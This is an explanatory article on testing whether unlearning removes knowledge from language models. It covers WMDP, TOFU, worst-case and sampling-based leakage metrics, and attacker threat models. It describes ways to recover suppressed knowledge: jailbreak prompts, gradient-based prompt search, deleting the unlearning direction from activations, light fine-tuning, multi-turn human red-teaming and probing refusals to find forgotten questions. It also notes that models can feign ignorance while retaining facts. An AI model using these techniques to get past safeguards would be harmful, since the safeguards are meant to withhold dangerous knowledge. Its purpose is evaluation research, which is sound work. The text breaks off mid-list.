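# Resistance to adversarial elicitation as a test of knowledge removal in language models

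## What unlearning is and how forgetting is usually tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. In a large language model, that knowledge might be a method for making a virus more dangerous, a private person's medical history or the text of a copyrighted novel. One standard for judging whether unlearning worked is resistance to adversarial elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to reveal knowledge it already holds, without teaching it that knowledge. A model meets the standard if the knowledge stays inaccessible even when someone tries hard to extract it, for example by rewording or translating the questions, or by reading the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer.

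The usual test is gentler and compares a model's scores before and after unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model with about seven billion parameters. Its score on four-option questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where blind guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Whether the low biology score reflects ignorance depends on what the method did to the model and on how the test turns the model's output into a score.

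### Why developers want removal, and why they rarely retrain

Li and colleagues trace the early interest in unlearning to data-protection law in the European Union and California. The concern was privacy, since a model that has memorised someone's record can repeat it to a stranger. Memorised books and articles raise much the same problem for copyright. In both cases the developer often knows exactly which text must be removed.

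Unlearning hazardous knowledge is a broader task than unlearning a list of documents, since the aim is to remove a whole topic. The main safeguard against misuse is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Attackers get past this training with jailbreak prompts, which they write or find through search. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning offers more protection, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks. This is true only if the method removes the knowledge. If the method only hides it, the developer has added another restriction for attackers to get past, which may be useful but does not provide the protection Li and colleagues describe.

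The cleanest way to remove knowledge is to retrain the model from scratch without the data that contained it. The retrained model has no hidden knowledge of the material because it was not trained on it. Developers can rarely afford this, because a full training run is expensive and deletion requests keep arriving. They may also be unable to find the data. Language models learn from web collections of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and *TOFU* (2024), the paper that introduced one of the test beds described below, notes that it is hard to establish what those collections contain. Most work therefore adjusts the existing model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, to try to approximate the result of retraining. This is usually called approximate unlearning.

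The forget set is the data whose knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge should survive. The original model is the model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the model after it. A reference model is trained without the forget set. It shows how a model that never learned the material scores on a given test. That score is seldom zero, because a model that knows nothing about a subject can still guess, and some wrong answers are easy to rule out on general grounds.

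### How the methods work

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study prepared for a conference in February 2027, write the common objective as a sum to minimise:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model does badly, in some specified sense, on the forget set, and the retain loss is low when the model still does well on the retain set. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two losses. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

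*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set instead of lowering it. The objective has no stopping point, and Fan and colleagues note that the method often causes the model to collapse generally.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed *negative preference optimization* (NPO) as a fix for gradient ascent. NPO treats forget-set answers as examples of what the model should not produce. It weights each answer's contribution to the update by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), where *r* is the unlearned model's probability of the answer divided by the original model's, and β is a positive constant. At the start *r* is 1, so the weight is 1 and the update matches gradient ascent. As the model becomes less likely to produce the answer, *r* and the weight fall towards zero.

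*RMU* (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at its intermediate layers while processing text. It pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a meaningless direction and keeps those for retain-set text near their original values. Li and colleagues applied this method to Zephyr-7B.

*Refusal training*, by contrast, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" or a polite refusal. Fan and colleagues count it as a separate family of unlearning methods, but its forget loss rewards only a change in the model's replies, so a model can fully minimize the loss and still retain every fact.

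It is less clear what the other methods do to stored knowledge. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular texts, and RMU garbles an intermediate computation. Any of these might destroy the knowledge or leave it in the weights and block only its usual route to the output. The training objectives don't determine which happens, so researchers have to test.

### WMDP, MMLU and letter scoring

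The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP, is the standard test for hazardous knowledge. Specialists in biology, computer security and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions, which have four options each. The questions cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components of dangerous material, because publishing the material itself would help the people the benchmark is meant to hinder. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

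The number of questions in WMDP depends on the version. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave the total as 4,157. The paper published under the same title at the ICML conference in 2024 has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 computer security and 408 chemistry. One revision of the preprint gives the larger total in its abstract, but its breakdown by category adds up to the smaller one. Below, WMDP means the 3,668-question version unless otherwise noted.

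Multiple-choice answers are usually scored by letter. The prompt contains the question, the options marked A to D and the word "Answer:". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and the evaluator takes whichever of the four letters has the highest logit as the model's choice. The model never writes an answer. This method takes little compute and leaves no room for disputes about grading. Because models are sensitive to small changes in wording, Li and colleagues used a public software package to keep prompts the same from model to model. As a result, each question is tried in only one form.

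Letter scoring also returns a choice every time, because one of the four letters scores highest even when the model would have written gibberish or refused. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish a model that answers wrongly from one that has stopped functioning on the topic, and it can make refusal training look like a failure even when the model declines every such question in conversation. Fan and colleagues added questions that the model must answer in its own words, and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked.

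Random guessing on 1,273 biology questions would average 25%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Zephyr's score of 31.2% is about five standard errors higher. The difference may come from knowledge that survived or from a general skill at ruling out implausible options, which a model ignorant of hazardous biology would also have. A reference model could distinguish between these explanations, but Li and colleagues compare their models with random guessing.

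Li and colleagues write that a low score on WMDP suggests a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a high score does not make it dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with, but much weaker for one that a developer has just trained to do badly on this kind of material. As a precaution, they kept the WMDP questions out of the unlearning data, using research papers on the same subjects for biology, and they held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on the private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning, so the effect reaches beyond the published questions, although the private ones share their format.

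A low forget-set score means little if the model has also lost its general abilities, so evaluators usually check those with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). This exam has four-option multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects from physics to law, and evaluators score it by letter in the same way. LLMU, an older unlearning method that Li and colleagues ran for comparison, shows why the check is needed, because it lowered Zephyr's WMDP biology score by about 4 points and its MMLU score by more than 13.

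MMLU is a coarse measure, though, because its average over many subjects can barely change while accuracy on one of them collapses. The RMU version of Zephyr lost one point overall, but its accuracy on the virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%. Fan and colleagues add that MMLU does not fully capture the damage that methods such as NPO do to a model's free writing.

### Fictitious authors and Harry Potter

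Pratyush Maini and colleagues designed TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, to get around the lack of a reference model. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent 200 authors from attributes such as a birthplace and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because these authors are fictional, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, on those 4,000 pairs. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two side tests, 100 questions related to real authors and 117 on general world facts, that check whether the model has also lost other knowledge.

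Because the model learns the knowledge through fine-tuning, researchers can build a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the retained authors. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses three reference models, fine-tuned on 99%, 95% and 90% of the authors, and plots how closely each unlearning method approaches them.

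Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the reference model. For each forget-set question, the evaluator computes a truth ratio for both models, which compares the probability the model assigns to a reworded correct answer with the probabilities it assigns to altered, false ones. The evaluator then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests whether two samples come from the same distribution, on the two sets of ratios. The resulting p-value is the forget quality, and a value near zero means that the two models detectably differ. *Negative Preference Optimization* treats any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

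That threshold is lenient. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models, and with just 40 questions in the 1% task, it can miss one fairly easily. Unlike accuracy, though, the measure penalises overshooting. A model that rates the true answer as extremely unlikely can be distinguished from one never trained on data about the author, which would have no basis for such a rating. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* reports runs in which forget quality reached its ceiling and then fell as unlearning continued.

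*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses TOFU, applying it to a series of deletion requests. It computes forget quality over all the requests together, so a method scores worse if facts deleted early resurface later. Fan and colleagues prefer WMDP, partly because fine-tuning a model on TOFU's fictitious authors damages its general abilities before unlearning begins. TOFU may also be unrealistic, because facts learned from a few thousand tidy question-answer pairs may be easier to remove than facts absorbed from many documents over months of training.

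Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich attempted the harder kind of unlearning in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on text in which generic content replaced names and details specific to the Harry Potter books. When asked who Harry Potter is, the original model describes the hero of J.K. Rowling's novels, while the fine-tuned model describes a British actor, writer and director.

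Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 grade how much the model's continuations of Potter-related prompts drew on the books, and called this measure Familiarity. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that the unlearned model's Familiarity was 77% lower than the original's. They suspected that the measure overstated the forgetting, because a high grade requires the books' vocabulary and the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid that vocabulary. When they tested the models with trivia questions instead, most of the gap disappeared.

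### Two explanations of a low score

A model may score low on any of these tests because the knowledge is gone, or because it is still there but suppressed when the model answers the test's questions.

Suppression can be as crude as having a model feign ignorance. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examines simple substitutes for unlearning, such as prompts and output filters, that leave the weights unchanged. Asked to complete a sentence about Hagrid and his magical creatures, Llama 2 replied, "I don't think I've ever heard of that before". The paper lists this reply as an example of correct unlearning, which it was by the paper's test, but the weights still held as much of the Harry Potter novels as before.

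Subtler forms are harder to detect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, RMU, which changes only three layers of the network, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". If so, the biology knowledge could survive in the layers that RMU didn't change, and accuracy would still drop from 63.7% to 31.2%.

The usual tests were not designed to distinguish knowledge that has been removed from knowledge the model has merely stopped giving out. Lynch and colleagues tabulated 17 earlier studies of unlearning in language models. Nearly all had run a basic forgetting test, and none had tried translated questions or jailbreak prompts. If the unlearned Zephyr still has the knowledge, an attacker who finds a cleverer way of asking may recover something close to the original 63.7%, rather than the guesses they would get if the knowledge were gone.

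## Average-case and worst-case definitions of forgetting

Li and colleagues asked the unlearned Zephyr each question in only one form, and the 31.2% they reported is an average over those questions. An attacker who wants one particular answer can ask for it in twenty ways and needs only one of them to work. The same model can therefore pass a test based on averages and fail one based on the best attempt.

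### The formulas

Take a forget set of N questions, and call any way of getting an answer out of the model a probe. The standard prompt is a probe, and so is a translated question, a jailbreak prompt or a classifier that reads the model's activations. Let s(i, p) be 1 if probe p gets the right answer to question i, and 0 if it doesn't. Average-case accuracy uses one standard probe, p₀:

average-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ s(i, p₀)

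Worst-case accuracy uses a set of allowed probes, P, and keeps the best result for each question:

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₚ s(i, p)

"Worst" here means worst for the developer, who wants both numbers to be low.

Best-attack accuracy reverses the order of the two operations. The evaluator first computes the mean accuracy of each probe over all the questions, then reports the highest mean:

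best-attack accuracy = maxₚ (1/N) × Σᵢ s(i, p)

Averaging over questions before taking the maximum over probes can give a much lower accuracy than taking the maximum first. Suppose there are 100 questions and five probes, and each probe recovers a different 20 answers with no overlap. Each probe's mean accuracy is 20%, so best-attack accuracy is also 20%, but worst-case accuracy is 100% because the probes together recover every answer. The two accuracies are equal only if a single probe does at least as well as all the others on every question.

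Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, use the per-question version. They wrote 100 forget-set questions about little-known historical subjects, such as the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and had language models reword each one 15 times. They asked the model each rewording on its own, and again after three retain-set questions with their answers. A question counts as forgotten only if every reply is wrong. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, accuracy under this procedure was 31% higher than with a single question before unlearning, and up to 43% higher afterwards. Nobody had tried to hide anything in the original model, so some of the gap comes from the fact that language models recall facts unreliably.

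Worst-case accuracy also depends on which probes are in P. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) listed 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They asked about each fact directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the event) and indirectly (without naming the event), with 15 variants of each question. After they applied RMU to the same Llama model, using only direct questions as the forget set, the model gave one of the 25 facts in answer to at least one direct variant, a worst-case accuracy of 4% over 15 wordings. Adding the indirect questions raised this to 80%, and the reverse questions alone gave 100%. Some of the 100% may be guesswork, since few space shuttles have broken apart and a model could name Challenger without knowing the detail in the question. Guesswork is less likely to explain the 80%, because the indirect questions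 ask for details such as the number of seconds into the flight.

### Guessing and the reference model

Lucky guesses accumulate under worst-case scoring. A model that knows nothing and picks at random gets a four-option question wrong 75% of the time. If an evaluator asks the question with five probes and the model guesses afresh each time, it answers correctly at least once with probability 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. With ten probes this rises to 94%, and with twenty to more than 99%.

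Best-attack accuracy barely changes in the same situation. On WMDP's biology questions, each probe's mean accuracy would usually fall within one or two percentage points of 25%, and the highest of five such means would average about 26%. The table compares this model, which guesses on every question, with one that reliably answers 40% of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest.

| | One probe | Best-attack accuracy, five probes | Worst-case accuracy, five probes |
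|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 25% | about 26% | about 76% |
| Knows 40% of the answers | 55% | about 56% | about 86% |

The gap between the two models is 30 points with one probe but less than 10 points when the evaluator keeps the best result for each question. With twenty probes, both models would score over 99%, and the scores would no longer distinguish them. On multiple-choice questions, worst-case accuracy can therefore hide the difference it is meant to measure, so best-attack accuracy is the safer choice. Worst-case accuracy works better when a model is unlikely to answer correctly by chance.

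The 76% figure assumes independent guesses, which real models may not make. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) scored a Zephyr model unlearned with NPO on the best of up to 128 answers to each WMDP biology question. Independent guessing would have brought the score close to 100%, but it stayed at 26% however many answers they counted. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. An ignorant model's worst-case score might therefore be close to 25%, close to 76% or somewhere else, depending on how its guesses change from probe to probe.

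The evaluator has to measure the baseline by running every probe on the reference model and combining the results in the same way, because no formula supplies it. If an unlearned model has a worst-case accuracy of 70% and the reference model also reaches 70%, the test has found no sign of retained knowledge. If the reference model reaches only 40%, the 30-point gap needs an explanation. Comparing the 70% with the reference model's score on the standard prompt would count the extra lucky guesses that come from trying many probes as knowledge that survived unlearning.

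Reference models rarely exist for facts that a model learned during its main training. Singh and colleagues avoid the need for one by asking open questions whose answers are specific dates, names or places, which a model is very unlikely to guess. They criticise TOFU because many of its questions are yes-or-no, so a model that has forgotten a fact still has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With five independent guesses, it would be right at least once 97% of the time.

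Open questions need a judge, however, and the judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Singh and colleagues used another language model to grade the replies. If such a judge accepted 1% of wrong replies, independently each time, a model without the knowledge would have a worst-case accuracy of 26% with thirty replies per question. The judge can't have erred that often on the model trained with their own method, which scored 0% over 100 questions and about 3,000 replies. But they had trained that model to answer "No idea", which a judge is unlikely to mistake for a correct answer.

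### An answer among B candidates

Worst-case accuracy gives the attacker a further advantage, because the evaluator has the answer key and can see which of the thirty replies is right. Someone who is asking because they don't know the answer may be unable to pick it out. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, build this problem into their definition. An attack produces a set Cᵢ of B candidate answers to question i, and it succeeds if the true answer yᵢ is among them:

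AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the true answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. Patil and colleagues call B the attack budget. Earlier studies mostly counted an attack as successful only if the model revealed the secret in one attempt, which is equivalent to setting B to 1.

Patil and colleagues justify larger budgets with three situations. A thief with a list of possible passwords can try each one. Someone who wants to harass a person can write to every email address on a list without knowing which is real. And a person who has asked a developer to delete their work address already knows the address, and is unlikely to be satisfied if a simple method reliably produces it in a list of ten. With a budget of 20 candidates, they recovered 38% of supposedly deleted facts by reading activations and 29% by rephrasing questions.

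The definition fits short facts much better than hazardous skills. An attacker can rule out a wrong phone number with one call. But if a procedure has ten steps and an attack returns 20 candidates for each, there are about ten trillion combinations, and the attacker may be able to test only complete procedures. Even if the candidates included every correct step, they would be of little use to someone who couldn't recognise the correct ones.

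The budget also has to be small compared with the number of plausible answers. With a budget of four, an attacker can get every four-option question right by trying each option. If the answer is a country, twenty different random guesses from about 200 countries would succeed a tenth of the time, and more often if the attacker starts with the likelier ones. For a ten-digit phone number, the chance of a lucky guess is negligible. Here too, the fair comparison is how often the true answer appears among B candidates from the reference model, which never learned it.

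### One successful recovery

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose that unlearning of hazardous knowledge has failed if there is at least one way to recover significant accuracy, either without changing the model's weights or by updating them only with data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

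The data is restricted because a model can learn hazardous biology from a biology textbook even if it knew none before. If its accuracy returns after training on unrelated text, the answers must have already been in the weights. Nobody can calculate the mutual information between a training set and a body of knowledge exactly, so Łucki and colleagues judge it by subject. They use general Wikipedia articles and retain-set text, which excludes the hazardous material by design. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples recovered most of the accuracy that RMU had suppressed.

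In the notation above, this is a condition on best-attack accuracy. Each attack gets one score over the whole question set, and one high score is enough for the model to fail, so lucky guesses by different attacks on separate questions are not combined. The criterion gives no number for "significant", though the reference model's score under the same attack would be a natural threshold. It also restricts what the attacker puts in the training data but not what they put in the prompt, although a prompt can supply the model with an answer just as well.

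### Asking the same question many times

So far each probe has produced one reply, but a language model can give many replies to the same prompt. Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so returns the same reply each time. Deployed systems usually sample, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an attacker can repeat a prompt until the answer appears. If one sample reveals the answer with probability q, at least one of k samples does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 1%, greedy decoding might never reveal the answer, while 128 samples would reveal it 72% of the time.

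Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, calculate an upper limit on the probability that a model leaks an answer. The evaluator draws n replies to a question and counts the number, S, that leak the answer. The limit is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. It holds with probability at least 1 − α for any distribution of replies. If none of 1,024 replies leaks and α is 0.01, the limit is about 0.45%.

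To account for partial leaks, they score each reply from 0 to 1 and bound the probability that the score exceeds a chosen level x. The bound is the observed share of replies above x plus √(ln(1/α) / 2n), a margin of about 4.7 percentage points for the same n and α. They also offer a simpler score for use during development, the mean leakage plus twice its standard deviation. They add the standard deviation because two models with the same greedy reply, or the same mean, can differ widely in how often they leak a lot.

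Scholten and colleagues tried the first limit on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but with sampling, the upper limit on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The limit is deliberately cautious, so the true rates may be lower, but sampling did produce correct answers that greedy decoding had missed.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the attacker's expected best result directly. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent replies to one question, then

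leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

With k at 1, this is the average leakage per reply. To estimate it for larger k, they draw 200 replies per question and average the maximum over every possible group of k replies, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing k replies once.

The table shows some of their results on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each figure is the average percentage of questions for which at least one of k replies implied the correct answer, as judged by a separate model. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK is another unlearning method.

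| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from such curves that current methods provide only an illusion of forgetting, but the reference model's scores make that conclusion too strong for some of the methods. The reference model never saw the fictitious authors, yet it answers 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts, perhaps because many of them are easy to guess. NPO scores about 4 points above the reference model with one sample and 12 points above it with 128, which suggests retained knowledge. BLUR-NPO stays below the reference model throughout.

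An unlearned model can leak less than the reference model on average and still leak more on individual questions. One TOFU question asks for the main field of a fictitious author's books, and the correct answer is leadership. The most revealing of the reference model's 128 replies was psychology. BLUR-NPO also answered psychology when sampled once, but at least one of 128 samples gave leadership. This single example proves little, since leadership is not hard to guess, but it shows why evaluators should compare the two models on each question as well as in total.

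Repetition can also change the ranking of methods. With one sample, LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO, but with 128 it leaked more often. A developer choosing between them would need to know how many times an attacker can ask, and with what settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage depended most on top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. With a low top-p, drawing more replies barely increased leakage on TOFU because unlikely tokens were excluded. With a high top-p, sampling sometimes picked an improbable first token of the true answer, after which the model gave the rest of the answer high probability.

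All these measures hold the prompt fixed, which Scholten and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A full worst-case measure would take the maximum over both prompts and samples, which would give a model without the knowledge even more chances to guess correctly.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A claim that a model has lost some knowledge implies that no possible probe can recover it. A finite number of failed probes can't prove this, because another probe might succeed. A single successful probe refutes the claim, provided that it recovers more from the model than it would from the reference model and doesn't supply the answer itself.

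Adding probes to the set P can raise worst-case accuracy but never lower it. A worst-case score of 3% therefore means that the probes tried so far recovered 3%, and a better probe may recover more. For example, prompts alone did not recover the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, but Łucki and colleagues then recovered nearly all of it by changing the model's activations. Peleg and colleagues reached 3% with their own unlearning method on three models, and found that adding questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks raised the worst case by no more than two points for any method. They say they cannot rule out blind spots in their test.

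Sampling has the same limitation even when the prompt never changes. An evaluator who sees no leaks in 1,024 replies can conclude with 99% confidence that each reply has less than a 0.45% chance of leaking. But if the true chance were 0.45%, another 1,024 replies would contain at least one leak 99% of the time.

Failed probes are still evidence, but how strong it is depends on how good the probes are at finding hidden knowledge. An evaluator can check this by testing them on a model that certainly has the knowledge but has learned to refuse. Łucki and colleagues included such a model for comparison. If a probe can't get past that model's refusals, its failure on an unlearned model is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

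### The case for averages

Average-case measures make sense when the danger is accidental disclosure. Most people who talk to a chatbot aren't attacking it, and for them the expected number of leaks is the number of relevant questions multiplied by the average leak rate. If that rate is one in 10,000, a million questions will produce about 100 leaks. Worst-case accuracy can't be used to estimate this number, because it scores a fact that leaks every time the same as one that leaks once in thirty carefully chosen attempts. For a user who asks once, the relevant column of the table above is k = 1, where NPO is only 4 points worse than the reference model.

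Trying to remove the last few points of a model's worst-case score on the forget set can also badly damage its other abilities. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, gradient ascent brought that score to 0%, but the model also scored 0% on the retain set because the method had destroyed it. Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent gave 2% on the forget set, but when a judge compared the resulting model's general replies with the original's, its win rate was 0.22, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. Peleg and colleagues found subtler damage after unlearning the Challenger disaster from a narrow training set. Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the original model answered correctly, while all but one of the unlearned models gave a wrong answer or gibberish.

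This damage is a reason to measure other abilities as well as forgetting, and an average suits that purpose. Singh and colleagues and Peleg and colleagues both use the worst case for the forget set and the average for the retain set. Peleg and colleagues argue that the two sets need different treatment because the facts to forget are few and must stay forgotten however the model is asked about them, whereas the knowledge to keep is everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. Patil and colleagues combine the two measures in one objective, AttackSuccess@B + λ × damage, where λ sets how much lost ability the developer will accept for better deletion. They leave λ to be judged for each application, since a leaked home address and a slightly worse trivia score have no common unit.

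The defence based on ordinary users is much weaker for hazardous knowledge, where unlearning is meant to stop attackers. Attackers choose their own wording, so an average over the developer's wordings is a poor guide to what they will obtain. Even for privacy, a low average is only limited reassurance if a single leak is enough to expose the secret.

Singh and colleagues take the stricter view that rules such as the European Union's right to erasure require that nobody be able to recover the information at all. No model could meet that requirement literally for facts that are easy to guess, as the reference model's 62% on TOFU shows. A developer could instead meet the requirement that no allowed probe recovers more from the unlearned model than from a model that never learned the facts.

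## What the attacker is assumed to see, know and change

An evaluator who looks for the most successful attack has to decide which attacks to allow. Someone using a chat product can only type messages and read the replies, while someone who has downloaded the model's weights can inspect and change them. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about an attacker a threat model. Two evaluators who assume different attackers can test the same unlearned model and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

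### Six kinds of access

The table orders kinds of access from least to most. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A model has open weights if anyone can download it. Gradients measure how small changes to an input would change the output.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Probes that need it | Matching deployment |
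|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | Hold a conversation and read the text | Rewording, translation, role-play, repeated questions | Chat product |
| Output probabilities and reply openings | See how likely each token was, and write the first words of the reply | Letter scoring, replies with a supplied opening | API, if the provider allows it |
| Gradients | Calculate which changes to a prompt would make a wanted answer likelier | GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search for a token string that produces a wanted output | Open weights |
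| Reading activations | Record the model's intermediate numbers | Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and the logit lens, which converts activations into predicted tokens | Open weights |
| Altering activations | Change the intermediate numbers while the model runs | Removing the direction that unlearning added | Open weights |
| Changing weights | Train the model further or delete some of its weights | Fine-tuning, pruning | Open weights, and partly APIs that offer fine-tuning |

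Anyone who downloads a model gets all six kinds of access at once. The last four rows are separate because each lets an evaluator run a different test, not because they describe separate groups of attackers. The order of the rows isn't strict, since some APIs let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights or activations. Li and colleagues suggest that in that case the provider could run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before serving the model.

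An attacker may need more access to find a prompt than to use it. GCG needs gradients during its search, but the attacker could send the resulting string through an API as ordinary input. This matters most when the attacker can search on an open copy of the deployed model or on a closely related model.

More access doesn't guarantee better recovery. On the RMU version of Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues measured 29.9% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions with ordinary prompts. Reading activations with the logit lens gave 31.8% at the best layer. A prefix found with a modified version of GCG gave 53.9%, and altering activations gave 64.7%. An evaluator who reads a model's activations and finds nothing therefore can't rule out that a prompt would recover the knowledge.

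Attackers who see only a model's outputs are usually called black-box, and those who see its internals white-box, but these labels are too loose to replace such a list. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts GCG as black-box, as does *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method. *BLADE*'s black-box tests also include a check for whether a text was in the training data. That check relies partly on gradients, which an ordinary API customer can't see. "Gray-box" is used even more loosely. In *CBD* (2026), which proposes unlearning for models available only through an API, it refers to methods that use token logits, while Shankar and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows facts such as the model's architecture.

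### Threat models in published tests

Li and colleagues designed their WMDP evaluation for an API attacker who sees output tokens and logits but no activations. Scoring the model by its logits for the answer letters fits that assumption. They also trained linear probes, because a model might contain knowledge that doesn't show in its logits. They acknowledge that their method does not stop people from re-teaching hazardous knowledge to a model with open weights. They propose serving the unlearned model to ordinary customers and giving vetted researchers restricted access to the original, which works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

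In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), human testers at the company Scale AI worked through a chat window. They couldn't see output probabilities, edit the model's earlier replies or write the start of a new reply. They could continue a conversation for as many turns as they liked and choose among three temperatures, which set how random the replies are. The testers spent 240 hours in total on 43 WMDP biology questions, rewritten to require free-form answers. They recovered more from an RMU model than six automated attacks combined, two of which used gradients, so skill and time can compensate for limited access.

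*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes a deliberately weak attacker, who asks plain questions in varied formats and uses no search or optimisation. It justifies this choice by arguing that such questions resemble ordinary use. The methods it tested still struggled, and a failure against this attacker is serious because almost anyone could reproduce it.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses two attackers. One sees only text from an API. The other has the unlearned weights and a small part of the forget set, but neither the original model nor any version saved during unlearning.

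Łucki and colleagues give the attacker the most access. The attacker can change weights and activations, and has either the original model or an equivalent made by fine-tuning away the unlearning. This is a strange assumption for a real attack, because someone who has the original model can ask it the question. Łucki and colleagues compare the two models' activations to find the direction that unlearning introduced, then remove it. The resulting 64.7% is strong evidence that the unlearned weights still hold the knowledge, but much weaker evidence about what an API customer could obtain.

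### What the attacker knows

An attacker's access to the model doesn't determine what they know about the removal. Someone with only a chat window may know exactly which fact was removed, while someone with the full weights may not.

Most tests assume that the attacker knows the question whose answer the model was meant to forget, and some assume much more. *REBEL* (2026) uses a second language model to rewrite each question to get past the unlearning, with only text access to the target model. This second model is also given the correct answer. A real attacker who had the answer would have no reason to attack, so *REBEL* measures whether a successful prompt exists and is weaker evidence of whether someone without the answer would find one. A prompt written with knowledge of the answer may also reveal part of it.

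Attackers can also know how the developer did the unlearning. Łucki and colleagues adapted their prompt search to RMU by looking for prefixes that keep the model from recognising hazardous text. An attack that exploits knowledge of a particular defence is called adaptive. It is reasonable to assume attackers have this knowledge if the method is public, and cautious to assume so if it isn't.

For hazardous knowledge, it is fair to assume that the attacker knows the question, because people who want to misuse a model usually know what to ask. With private information, the question itself can contain the secret. If a hospital's assistant answers most questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals something about the patient even if the model never gives the answer.

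### Finding the forgotten question

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested whether an attacker could discover the forgotten questions. Their attacker sees only text replies and has no access to the forget set, the original model or the model's internals. The attacker does have a collection of retained prompts, which the developer did not ask the model to forget.

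Their method, Targeted Active Search, looks for unusual refusals in five steps:

1. It extracts names from the retained prompts and turns the prompts into templates. "Where was Evelyn Desmet born?" becomes a question with a gap for any name.
2. It puts names into templates, sends the questions to the model and scores how closely each reply resembles a refusal, using a list of typical phrases and a measure of similarity to known refusals.
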